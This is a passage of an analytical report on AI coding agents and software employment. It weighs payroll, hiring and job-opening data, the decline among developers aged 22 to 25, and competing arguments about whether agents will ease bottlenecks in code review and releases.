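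The measured time savings would not easily produce a 9 per cent shortfall. If the elasticity of demand is 0.5, AI would have had to cut the hours per unit of software by 17 per cent, but Chen and Stratton's upper limit implies a cut of 11 per cent. If customers bought no more software when it got cheaper, a 9 per cent cut would be enough. The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause, because the slowdown dates from around 2022, when AI tools mostly completed lines of code, and the large gains came later, with agents.

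Employers may also have cut back before any savings arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide in which 21 per cent had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and 2 per cent had made them because of AI already in use. The survey covers all kinds of work, so it can't show how much of the shortfall in coders' jobs comes from anticipation.

The BLS projection has held up reasonably well so far. It projected that developers' jobs would grow by 15.8 per cent over a decade, or about 1.5 per cent a year, and coders' jobs have grown by about 1 per cent a year. The comparison is rough, because coders include several occupations besides developers and most of the growth was measured before the projection was made. But the projection is much closer to what happened than a forecast of mass job losses would have been, even though computer programmers have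 an observed exposure of 75 per cent.

The 41 per cent fall in programmers' jobs between 2008 and 2018 came before generative AI, so a further fall of about 6 per cent by 2034 would not by itself be evidence of an AI effect. Job titles, official occupation codes and skills define overlapping groups of software workers, so figures for "coders", "developers" and "engineers" aren't interchangeable.

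### Young developers and hiring

The ADP payroll data show a much sharper change among the youngest developers. In July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak, according to the trade publication MarketingProfs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) places developers in the most exposed group of occupations, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the 18-point gap for workers aged 22 to 25. The gap for those aged 26 to 30 was 5 points, within the margin of error.

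Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 per cent of employment in the ADP sample in November 2022. If they made up a similar share of developers, a 20 per cent fall in their number would remove only about 1.5 per cent of all developer jobs.

ADP Research, the payroll company's research arm, found that the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years earlier, but Crane and Soto's household survey data show fast growth among coders over most of that period. ADP's data cover only its own clients, and the company classifies jobs itself, so the data are probably better for comparing age groups than for counting the country's developers.

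Job openings suggest a stronger market for software engineers than hiring does. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings for engineers at technology companies worldwide grew by 29 per cent in 2024, 15 per cent in 2025 and 2.5 per cent in the year to November 2026. American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers in the year to April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44 per cent while hires have fallen by 17 per cent.

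Rachitsky takes this gap as a sign that companies struggle to find good engineers. Advertisements may also have become a worse guide to hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which AI led employers to post more jobs that they had less intention of filling. The two series also cover different places. The fall in hires is the better guide to a young person's chances of entering the profession, but it exaggerates the effect on total employment if fewer engineers are leaving their jobs.

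Job advertisements also favour experienced people. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported in October that American software listings had risen by 15 per cent, led by senior and AI-related roles, while young developers' employment had fallen by 20 per cent. The second figure is so close to the one from July 2025 that it may be the same estimate, in which case it doesn't show that the decline has stopped.

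### Will better agents remove the bottlenecks?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to hold steady or grow. They compare software work to a sandwich whose outer layers are deciding what to build and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and accountability. Agents have mostly compressed the middle layer, designing and writing code. They argue that because this layer is already thin, making it instant and perfect would change little.

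They also give reasons to expect the outer layers to be harder to automate. When AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to make that decision, so the valuable choices move to a higher level. Law and professional norms can keep people accountable for important software even if AI becomes reliable. Cheaper software should also bring in many more customers, as it has since the 1950s, and companies would need more engineers to serve them.

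Some hiring data fit this view. Rachitsky reports that openings for product managers, who decide what a product should do, have risen by 56 per cent since the start of 2023, compared with 43 per cent for engineers. Product managers made up 21 per cent of hires in the five main product roles, up from 16 per cent in 2021.

Narayanan and Kapoor also find that reports of AI-driven layoffs are often poorly supported. The payments company Block credited AI when it announced 4,000 job cuts in February 2026, but its staff had more than tripled during the pandemic and it was under financial pressure. New York requires companies to disclose on notices of mass layoffs whether automation played a part. By late May 2026 only one had cited automation, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. This is weak evidence about AI's total effect, because companies may under-report it and, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out,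 AI mainly slows hiring rather than causing layoffs.

The claim that better AI won't ease the bottlenecks in the outer layers is harder to defend. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers had to send more changes back after firms adopted agents, so part of the bottleneck is code quality, which better models can improve. Demirer and colleagues think the outcome depends partly on whether future tools write code that needs less review. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT's business school, Eastwood reports that researchers expect improvements in AI to address the bottlenecks.

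The most intensive users show early signs of this. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8 per cent of contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours' worth of work, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Because the project had accepted these changes, they are better evidence than lines of code.

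Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built differently. Codex's developers also know the tool better than almost anyone else. OpenAI's agents finished fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, so even at OpenAI people have plenty of work to do.

Both sides of the argument can explain the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may be taking over the routine, easily checked work that used to justify hiring beginners, and people who expect agents to replace developers can see the fall as the first stage of that replacement. But Narayanan and Kapoor's account also implies fewer openings for people who mainly write code. Most of the known fall among young developers had happened by July 2025, before agents were in wide use, so it can't be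 evidence of what the 2026 agents are doing.

Data on review and releases would better distinguish the two views. If agents are removing the bottleneck, firms that use them should review changes faster, and releases should start to catch up with commits. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the gap between commits and releases should persist as models improve. Chen and Stratton's records end in March 2026, a few months after agents came into wide use at work, so their 12 per cent limit on output may already be out of date.
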